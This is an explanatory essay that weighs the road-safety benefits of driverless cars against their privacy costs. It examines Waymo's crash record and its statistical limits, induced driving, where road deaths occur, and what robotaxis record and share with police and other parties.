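# Road deaths and privacy: weighing the benefits of automated driving against its privacy costs

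## What is the argument that saving lives on the road outweighs privacy?

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and human error contributes to most of them. Companies have spent more than fifteen years building self-driving cars, partly in the hope of removing that error. These cars navigate by recording the street and the people on it. Some writers argue that saving lives matters so much more than avoiding these recordings that privacy objections should count for little, or at least should not delay the cars. Others reply that nobody has to choose between safety and privacy, or that deaths and losses of privacy should not be weighed against each other.

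### Automated driving and privacy

An automated driving system uses software and sensors to do all the driving within set conditions, such as the mapped streets of one city, and needs no human driver while those conditions hold. Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring, keeps a car at its speed and in its lane, but the person at the wheel must keep watching and is still the driver. The policy researchers Thierer and Hagemann (2014) reproduce an early scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars*. At level 2 the car combines functions such as cruise control and lane centring under a driver's supervision, and at level 4 the occupant only supplies a destination. NHTSA later adopted a six-level scale from the engineering body SAE International,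 which makes the same distinction. A robotaxi is a hired car that an automated driving system drives with no driver on board.

Automated cars carry cameras because much of what a driver has to know is conveyed only by colour, text or gesture, such as a red light, a temporary road sign or a police officer's raised hand. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the position and movement of objects, but they cannot tell a red light from a green one. The cameras have to cover every direction, so they also capture people on the pavement.

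Writers on privacy define it in two main ways. Some define it as the extent to which people can control who learns what about them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed instead that information carries the norms of the setting it came from, and that privacy is lost when sharing the information breaks those norms. For example, a doctor can share a patient's test results with a specialist under the norms of medicine, but would break those norms by sharing them with the patient's employer.

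The two accounts lead to different conclusions about a person whom a robotaxi films walking into a clinic. On the control account, that person has lost little privacy, because they never controlled who saw them on a public street. But passers-by normally glance and forget, and a company breaks that norm when it stores a recording that it may later hand to someone else, so on Nissenbaum's account the pedestrian has lost privacy. Legal thinking often starts from a low expectation of privacy in cars. A review published by the National Academies notes that people often contrast vehicles with homes, as if the two were at opposite ends of a spectrum of reasonable expectations.

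### The premises

People who argue that road safety outweighs privacy seldom write the argument out in full. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year.
2. Automated driving would prevent a large share of those deaths.
3. Automated driving brings a loss of privacy.
4. Nothing would prevent the deaths as well without that loss.
5. The loss of privacy is less bad than the deaths.
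6. So people should accept the loss of privacy.

The death toll is the firmest part of the argument. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts 1.16 million road deaths in 2025 in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). An older figure of about 1.19 million is still widely used, and appears in WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a fact sheet from two months earlier. The 21% in the headline is the fall in the death rate per head of population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9% because the population grew, as iRAP's *WHO new data*, a notice by a road-assessment charity, makes clear. Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths* reports a higher *Lancet* estimate of 1.34 million for 2023. The gap between the estimates is as large as the yearly toll of several big countries, but the argument's premise holds with any of them.

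Robotaxis mostly do not operate where the roads are deadliest. According to WHO, 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, and more than half of the people killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. WHO also reports that deaths fell 36% in its European region and rose 17% in its African region, which has the highest death rate.

The benefit to weigh against privacy is the number of deaths that automated driving would prevent, which can be far smaller than the total number of road deaths. Early advocates relied on projections for the United States by the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, made when the country had about 33,000 road deaths a year. Eno expected more than 1,000 fewer deaths a year if one car in ten drove itself, and 9,600 fewer if half did. Thierer and Hagemann quote both figures. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, in *Driving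 in the Networked Age*, an essay of about 2015, quotes a third, 21,700 lives saved at 90%. These projections were made before any robotaxi service existed. They show that the benefit depends on how many people switch, whereas even a single car with cameras records strangers from its first day on the road.

Critics can challenge the premise that nothing else would prevent the deaths equally well, because other measures also save lives and some of them record nobody. WHO estimates that correct helmet use cuts a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash more than sixfold, and motorcyclists account for nearly a third of road deaths. Defenders of automated driving can reply that a country can have both helmets and robotaxis, and that the deaths helmets don't prevent still count.

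The other objection concerns the cars themselves. A car may need live camera images to brake for a child without needing to keep them for months afterwards. An advocate therefore has to show how much safety each use of data adds, and cannot defend every use by citing the safety benefit of automated driving as a whole.

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on the principle that people should accept a smaller harm whenever doing so averts a greater one. Most societies do not apply that principle consistently. They do not compel anyone to give blood, though the loss to the donor is small and the blood saves lives. But they do compel every motorist to display a number plate, a loss of anonymity imposed partly for safety, and hardly anyone objects. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether filming by robotaxis is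 more like compulsory blood donation or compulsory number plates.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the argument is that privacy concerns should not delay the deployment of automated driving. The weak form is that the loss of privacy is one drawback, like lost jobs or extra traffic, to weigh against the lives saved, and that a government may attach conditions to deployment to protect privacy.

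The strong form of the argument is mainly about timing, and even people who value privacy can accept it. Suppose that a fleet would prevent 1,000 deaths in its first year. Pausing for a year to settle the privacy rules would then mean 1,000 more deaths, while the rules could just as well come a year late. This reasoning counts only against privacy rules that keep cars off the road, not against rules that lawmakers can write while the cars are running, such as a limit on how long a company keeps its footage. It also assumes that a later law can repair a loss of privacy, which is doubtful once other people hold copies of the recordings.

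The weak form of the argument is easy to accept, and many critics of robotaxis do accept it. Those who reject it regard privacy as a right that no total benefit can override. Everyone else disagrees about how much recording is justified, on what conditions, and for how many lives saved.

### Who has argued this way

Thierer and Hagemann come closest to the strong form of this argument. Writing from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, they defend "permissionless innovation", the idea that governments should allow new technology unless someone can show a serious and immediate threat. They devote a section to privacy and call the concerns "warranted", but say that these should not be "an argument for forestalling continued innovation".

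One reason Thierer and Hagemann give is that the privacy concerns are not unique to automated driving, since navigation devices and in-car services already collect location data. This is true for passengers but much less so for pedestrians, who have bought no service and are not filmed by in-car navigation devices. Thierer and Hagemann also expect people to adapt, as they did to the telephone and the camera. But adaptation is weak evidence that a loss was small, because people also get used to things they cannot practically refuse.

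They would let the cars go ahead and leave remedies for privacy violations by companies to best practice, the Federal Trade Commission and the courts. But they want new law requiring police to obtain a warrant, based on probable cause, before accessing data from connected cars. They treat the state differently because governments can fine and imprison people.

Hoffman is in more of a hurry than they are, and more worried. He wants society to do "everything we can" to bring the change forward, including banning human drivers from many roads. But he also warns that the cars will be able to "record and store your every move", and that travellers cannot leave the car behind as they can a phone. He asks for "extremely transparent" companies, expects consumers to demand regulations that let them control their privacy, and wants public records of how agencies use the data. He therefore holds the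 weak form of the argument. Hoffman also thinks the hours that passengers get back will far exceed the hours of life saved by preventing fatal crashes. To the extent that he is right, privacy is being weighed partly against convenience, which is a much weaker reason to give it up than saving lives.

The best-known advocate of the recent public-health version of this argument is Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who published an op-ed in the *New York Times* in late 2025. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its central passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Slotkin compares automated driving to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and he sees a "public health imperative" to expand the use of the cars quickly. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that if road deaths were a disease, "we would have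 declared war." In May 2026, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter from clinicians. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that the letter relies on a study by employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, and that Slotkin says he has no financial interest in any such company.

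Neither the trial comparison nor the letter's demands, as Axios lists them, deal with privacy. The signatories ask for standard crash reporting from all companies and for an end to "unwarranted regulatory barriers". The comparison could easily include privacy, since a board that stops a drug trial early for benefit also sees the data on side effects, and recording strangers would be a side effect. Schneier contrasts Slotkin's passage with the view of a co-author of a forthcoming book on automated driving, who uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion and thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. That version leaves out the control group, since a trial is decided by whether more people die with the treatment than without it.

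The blogger Andy Masley makes the argument more bluntly in *A lot of arguments for legalizing autonomous vehicles in your city*. He writes that 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, that any policy on cars should first consider how to stop these deaths, and that "everything else is secondary to that." He evidently does not consider privacy negligible, though, because the post ends with a list of real problems that includes the "massive amounts of personal data" the cars collect.

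The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the most widely read version of the argument in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), a version that does not mention privacy. In the passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he attributes more than 90% of crashes to human errors such as drinking or texting, which computers do not do. He concludes that replacing all human drivers would cut deaths by about 90% and would be "likely to save the lives of one million people every year". He reaches this conclusion too quickly, because he removes the human errors without adding any that a computer might make, although he concedes that self-driving vehicles have problems of their own. He weighs the lives saved against jobs rather than privacy, arguing in *Reboot for the AI revolution*, an essay for *Nature*, that banning safer vehicles to protect drivers' jobs would be counterproductive.

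Harari is an awkward ally for anyone who wants privacy to give way. A chapter of the same book is subtitled "Big Data is watching you". In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he recommends letting algorithms drive just after warning that a system with enough data about people can manipulate their emotions and sell them anything, "whether a product or a politician". When governments began tracking phones during the Covid-19 pandemic, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the choice between privacy and health was a false one. DataEthics' *Asking People to Choose Between Privacy and Health is a False Choice* summarises his argument that South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had relied far more on testing, honest reporting and public trust than on tracking apps. He was not writing about cars, but if the same is true of them, the fourth premise is false, because a country could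 have safer roads without giving up privacy.

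## How many road deaths could automated driving prevent?

Nearly all the public evidence that automated driving would prevent a large share of road deaths comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States and publishes both its mileage and its crashes. Its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. It is harder to establish whether they are also in fewer fatal crashes. The number of lives saved also depends on how much driving the cars replace, how much new driving they cause, and where they operate.

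### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020. The reduction in injury crashes was 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

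These percentages depend on the accuracy of the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo's researchers calculate it from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, they weight each part of a city by its share of Waymo's mileage. Finally, they adjust for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with it. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries, so the benchmark probably understates how often human drivers have serious-injury crashes.

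The benchmark still has weaknesses. It ranges from 0.10 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 predicted crashes. The mileage data don't include the time of day, although crash rates rise late at night, and none of the five cities gets much snow. In an earlier paper by Waymo staff, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) called for benchmarks with clearer reporting thresholds to reduce the uncertainty.

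The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. That makes it right for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with robotaxis, but a robotaxi that replaces a sober taxi driver will prevent fewer crashes than that estimate. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to compare its cars with taxis. The age of the cars seems to matter little. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for the newest ones.

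The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has since run its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers took the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each of the remaining 736 crashes, and only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the crashes that did, over about 50 million miles, and the researchers compared that rate with the rate for about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

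IIHS found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The second figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, although IIHS used a different method. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The analysis was independent, but it relied on crash reports written by the companies and mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. No other operator provides its mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

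Reports on individual crashes support the statistics. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone drove or cycled into it from another direction. Waymo's errors were mostly due to excessive caution, such as stopping where no car should stop.

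Waymo's comparison can miss that kind of error because it includes only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police records, which also omit vehicles that nobody hit. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways took a wrong route onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. One such case among 78 does not undermine an 82% reduction, but this kind of harm may grow as the cars reach faster roads.

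### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so evidence about them builds up slowly. In 2024 there were 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to the NHTSA figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. An automated fleet could therefore drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still be no safer than human drivers.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far would be enough. Suppose that each mile carries a small probability F of a death. The probability of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. If a fleet is really as dangerous as human drivers, a long death-free run becomes less and less likely as n grows. Once the probability of such a run has dropped to 5%, an observer who sees it can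 say with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. With C for the level of confidence, this gives:

C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0 and the logarithm of R is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock thought companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them first. Waymo has come close to 275 million miles by running a taxi service, but the calculation applies only if nobody dies, and people have died.

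In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published by Bloomberg in January, Zipper (2026) counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a stopped, empty Waymo in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability, an incident tracker for lawyers. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit a turning Waymo from behind, landed in front of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.

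Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes, but its data to June 2026 include three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Its percentages for each city imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, which is consistent with the locations of the two known fatal crashes. If both are among the three, Waymo's cars had been in two or three fatal crashes on the streets that the data cover.

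Zipper's article also includes a comparison in which Waymo looks worse than human drivers. Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles amount to one every 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that by this measure Waymo would have a higher death rate than the average driver.

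The two figures count miles differently. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the American figure counts the death against the miles of both cars. When a Waymo and a human driver collide and one person dies, the Waymo figure counts the death against the Waymo's miles alone. To show why comparing them is misleading, Waymo describes two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as bad when compared with their combined rate.

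A fair comparison counts vehicles in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. American crashes of all kinds involve 1.8 vehicles on average, but fatal crashes involve fewer because many of them kill a driver who hit nobody else. If we assume, for illustration, 1.5 vehicles for each death, a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash about every 53 million miles. Waymo's figure of 64 million miles would then be slightly better.

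Either way, two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's record at 127 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one fatal crash every 525 million miles to one every 18 million. The later data are a little more encouraging. On the same assumption, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars were in two or three. But if the cars were no safer than people, chance would still produce a count of two or fewer about one time in nine, and three or fewer about one time in four.

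The number of additional miles needed depends on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on 96 deaths. If the true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would be enough, and Waymo would reach that distance in under two years at its early 2026 pace.

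Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is more cautious. In an interview for the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he said that 100 million death-free miles would give only 60 or 70% confidence, that 300 million would give 95%, and that a death the next day would undo that confidence. He thought nobody would really know before about a billion miles, but has since told Zipper that clear comparisons will need around 2 billion. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical finding about deaths alone.

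Waymo's researchers used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are biased in the software's favor, because the sample includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid and leaves out any that a person would have avoided and the software would not. Zipper mentions such mistakes by robotaxis, which have driven into flood water and through an active crime scene.

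### Doubts about the record

Henry Liu, an engineering professor who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary driving is not "apples to apples", because they have mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo replies that its benchmark also excludes freeways. That answers the objection that the comparison is unfair, but it does not show how the cars would perform on fast roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have made a similar point about the cars being limited to pre-mapped urban roads.

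In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company then stopped its freeway service across the country, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Days later, Waymo filed two safety recalls that cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software by November 6.

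Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but they were not isolated. Earlier in 2026 the company had recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Another recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. These problems don't change the record on city streets, but they make it unwise to assume that the same 82% or 95% would hold on a motorway.

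Koopman thinks Waymo's injury figures may partly reflect how few people its cars carry. Around half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without a passenger. He estimates that a robotaxi carries half a person on average, while an ordinary taxi carries one and a half, including the driver. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to people in the car even if the driving were no better. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good reply for crashes in general but a weaker one for the 95% figure, since an empty car has no occupants who could be seriously injured.

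Another worry is that the software keeps changing. Liu doubts that it makes sense to pool miles from old and new versions, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo answers that it tests every release before using it, that researchers commonly pool versions when they study safety technology, and that recent miles dominate the total. Waymo did drive more than half of its 271.3 million miles after September 2025. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% both at the end of 2025 and in June 2026, so the releases of those months did not visibly worsen the record.

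Koopman is concerned about the next software release, because a fault can reach every car in the fleet at once, whereas a human driver's lapse is limited to that driver. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is examining whether the fix failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo had installed it.

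Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that a company cannot call its cars safe without describing this "human babysitting". Waymo answers that an outside auditor, the German firm TÜV SÜD, found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The helpers hardly matter when judging the present safety record, because the crash rate already includes whatever they contributed. But if that record depends on a certain number of helpers per car, it may not hold if a company uses fewer per car as it grows. The journalist Junko Yoshida complains that nobody outside the companies seems to know the ratio.

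The figures also cover only Waymo. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' former subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Understanding AI notes that Tesla removes the description of events from the crash reports it sends to NHTSA. A government that licensed every operator based on Waymo's record would be trusting most of them without comparable evidence of their safety.

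### Extra driving

Fewer deaths per mile do not guarantee fewer deaths, because people may travel more. Travelling becomes easier when nobody has to drive, so some people will take longer trips, accept a more distant job or leave the train for the car. This is induced driving, extra travel that happens because travel has become easier or cheaper. A simple formula brings it together with the other quantities:

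deaths = D × (1 − s × e) × (1 + g)

D is the present number of deaths, s is the share of driving that automated cars replace, e is the cut in risk per mile, and g is the growth in total driving. Zipper considers a pessimistic case in which automated cars do all the driving, are 20% safer than people and increase driving by 30%. Crashes would then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

This formula applies the average risk of all traffic to every extra mile. If automated cars do all the extra driving, those miles are safer than average, and the result becomes D × (1 − s × e + g × (1 − e)). The two versions give different results unless automated cars do all the driving.

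| Share replaced (s) | Cut in risk (e) | Extra driving (g) | Change in deaths, extra miles at average risk | Change in deaths, extra miles in automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 30% | +4% | +4% |
| 100% | 80% | 30% | −74% | −74% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | −22% | −34% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | +1% | −6% |
| 10% | 80% | none | −8% | −8% |

Zipper's argument depends on the 20% figure. If automated cars cut risk by about as much as Waymo reports for injuries, the extra driving they induce reduces the benefit but does not cancel it, unless the cars replace little human driving and the extra miles are as dangerous as the rest.

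Waymo makes a similar point but gets the arithmetic wrong. It says that because its cars prevent more than 80% of crashes, total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. If its cars did all the driving, total driving would have to grow by 400%, because at a fifth of the risk it takes five times as much driving to produce as many crashes. If they did a tenth of it, growth of 9% would be enough on the first version of the formula and 40% on the second. Waymo also cites studies in which shared automated cars reduce total driving. That could happen if strangers share rides, but Waymo's passengers do not do so today.

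The miles that robotaxis drive empty also count towards g. A private car seldom moves without its owner, so if someone replaces theirs with a robotaxi that is empty for half its miles, each mile they travel requires two miles of driving. An 82% cut in injury crashes per mile driven then becomes a 64% cut per mile travelled. Less of the benefit is lost when someone switches from an ordinary taxi, because ordinary taxis also drive around empty.

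For now, s, the share of miles driven by automated cars, matters most. Waymo drove about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026, a pace of roughly 0.006% of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. At the national death rate, human drivers covering all of Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had about three deaths, so that is roughly the most its cars could have prevented to date.

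### Where the deaths are

The largest claims about automated driving, such as Harari's million lives saved a year, apply a cut in risk to all the world's road deaths. But only about 8% of the 1.16 million annual deaths that WHO counts, or roughly 93,000, happen in rich countries. If automated cars took over all driving in those countries, cut the risk of death by 80% and caused no extra travel, they would save about 74,000 lives a year. They would save about 69,000 if people drove 30% more as a result, and about 37,000 if they replaced only half the driving and caused no extra travel.

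These are still large numbers. NHTSA estimates that about 36,600 people died on US roads in 2025, according to *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (Stobbe, 2026), so an 80% cut would save about 29,000 people a year in the United States alone. The result also depends little on which estimate of the world's deaths is right. The University of Washington researchers whose study Stobbe reports put 90% of deaths in poorer countries. Combining that share with the higher *Lancet* estimate of 1.34 million deaths raises the saving in rich countries to about 107,000 lives, a tenth of what Harari promises.

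Preventing a million deaths would require s × e to be about 0.86 worldwide. Even if automated vehicles cut risk by 95%, they would have to do nine-tenths of all driving, including driving by lorry and motorcycle. A robotaxi protects a motorcyclist only from the car it replaces, and not from lorries, potholes or the danger of riding without a helmet. The sensors are also expensive, which is a greater obstacle where incomes are low and where helmets or safer roads would save lives for less money.

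The cars may spread faster than this suggests. The Chinese company Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, about as many as Waymo had driven by the previous September. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about robotaxi crashes. Researchers abroad therefore have no reliable value of e for the largest fleets outside the United States. They also have none for Africa and South Asia, where no company has yet run a large service.

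## What do driverless cars record, and who has obtained the recordings?

A Waymo car has up to 29 cameras, according to FindLaw, as well as lidar, radar and microphones. It needs most of these sensors to drive. How much privacy people lose depends on whether the recordings leave the car, how long the company keeps them, and who else sees them. Waymo has published a lot about its data, but not how long it keeps video. Police have obtained its footage in some cases and failed to in others.

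### Outside the car

Most of what a driverless car could reveal about a stranger comes from its outside cameras, because lidar cannot show a face or the text on a number plate. The driving software interprets the images on board within a fraction of a second, because a car cannot wait for a distant server before braking. The car itself then has no use for most of the images.

In the part of its privacy policy that covers Europe, Waymo states that it stores camera and microphone data to map local roads and to test and improve its cars. If a car stops unexpectedly or detects a possible collision, remote staff may also look through its cameras live to find out why, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the safety plan that the company filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

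Waymo does not publish how much street video it uploads, but people in the United Kingdom can use a web form to request recordings of themselves, as data-protection law there allows. Waymo answers with a blurred clip of about 30 seconds from the time and place they specify, so it must keep at least some video of ordinary streets and be able to search it by time and place.

Blurring protects people best if it happens before anyone stores the video. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* reports that Waymo's outside cameras always blur faces. But Waymo warns Europeans that the data it collects in public "may include faces of individuals and vehicle licence plates", which suggests that at least some of the video starts out unblurred. If so, an unblurred original exists for a time, and a court could order Waymo to produce it or a thief could copy it. Waymo said in *Cameras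 inside the car*, a 2024 help page, that it did not design its systems to identify individuals from outside video, but someone else could still run facial recognition on a copy.

The outside microphones are meant to pick up sirens. Waymo says it has safeguards to limit how much human speech they collect, so they may still collect some.

### Inside the car

Waymo records video in the cabin during trips, but records sound there only while a rider is talking to its support staff or has switched the microphones on. According to its Californian safety plan, Waymo uses the cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in an emergency, enforce the in-car rules and improve its products. A taxi driver does most of these jobs by looking round. They have little to do with driving the car safely, although calling an ambulance quickly can save a life.

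Waymo's support staff can review video from inside a car and end a trip, according to Motor1's *How Do They Know?*. The article describes a group that got a call after trying to fit a fifth passenger into a car. Waymo denies using facial recognition or other biometric tools to identify passengers. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* describes an age check on an adult who looked too young to ride alone. Waymo does not publish how often its staff look into a cabin or what prompts them to.

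Cruise had a similar arrangement before it closed. Its *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* described three wide-angle ceiling cameras, live video for staff during support calls, and sound recording that stopped when the call ended. An operator with no driver in the car has reason to want another way to see what passengers do.

"Improving products" is the broadest of the stated uses. TechSpot reports that in April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased draft of Waymo's policy that described training generative AI on cabin video linked to a rider's identity, with a way to opt out. The draft also mentioned sharing riders' data to tailor advertisements, but Waymo replied that it had "no plans" to use the data for targeted ads. The current policy, from August 2026, does not mention generative AI, but it allows Waymo to use camera data to develop new products, which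 is broad enough to cover training.

### Trips and accounts

A regular rider's trip history probably reveals more than the video does. Waymo records the pickup point, drop-off point and route of each trip, and it also holds the rider's name, phone number and payment details. Most riders need a Google account, from which Waymo takes their email address and profile picture. If location services are on, the app also collects the phone's position whenever the rider is using the app, even between trips. Waymo then infers things such as which places a rider often visits. A few months of trips alone could point to a clinic, a church or a new partner's home.

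Waymo keeps trip history for as long as the rider's account is active. It gives no fixed period for keeping video. Under its policy, it may keep personal information for as long as is "reasonably necessary" for purposes that include investigations, legal claims and product improvement.

Several outside parties can see parts of the record. An employer that pays for a ride may learn who took it, when, and between which places, and a parent can follow a teenager's linked account live. Advertising partners receive identifiers and online activity, but not video. Waymo accepts that this sharing may count as "selling" data under California law, and riders can opt out. Waymo promises to share riders' data with its sister company Google only with the riders' consent, to obtain services from Google, or on the grounds that apply to any other third party. A company that bought Waymo could receive all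 the data.

### Police requests

By 2023, police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, had issued search warrants for Waymo footage, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. After a human driver hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles in 2025 and drove off, the city's police obtained video from a Waymo and posted a short clip on YouTube, asking the public to help identify the driver. The clip still carried a label marking it as Waymo's confidential commercial information.

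Neuman (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, that critics accused the police of using the cars as a mobile surveillance platform. During the 2025 Los Angeles protests against immigration raids, some protesters vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared that police could use the cars' video. There is no evidence that police did so.

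Waymo says police need formal legal authority to obtain its footage. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in 2025 that the company would challenge, limit or reject requests without it (Gizmodo, *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*). She repeated the point in November 2026, giving search warrants and court orders as examples, and added that Waymo checks the scope of each request before deciding what to release (EconoTimes, *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*).

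Waymo's privacy policy is looser than its practice of insisting on a warrant. Under the policy, Waymo may disclose personal information to comply with any "governmental request", although another passage adds the word "enforceable". The company could therefore relax its insistence on a warrant without rewriting the policy.

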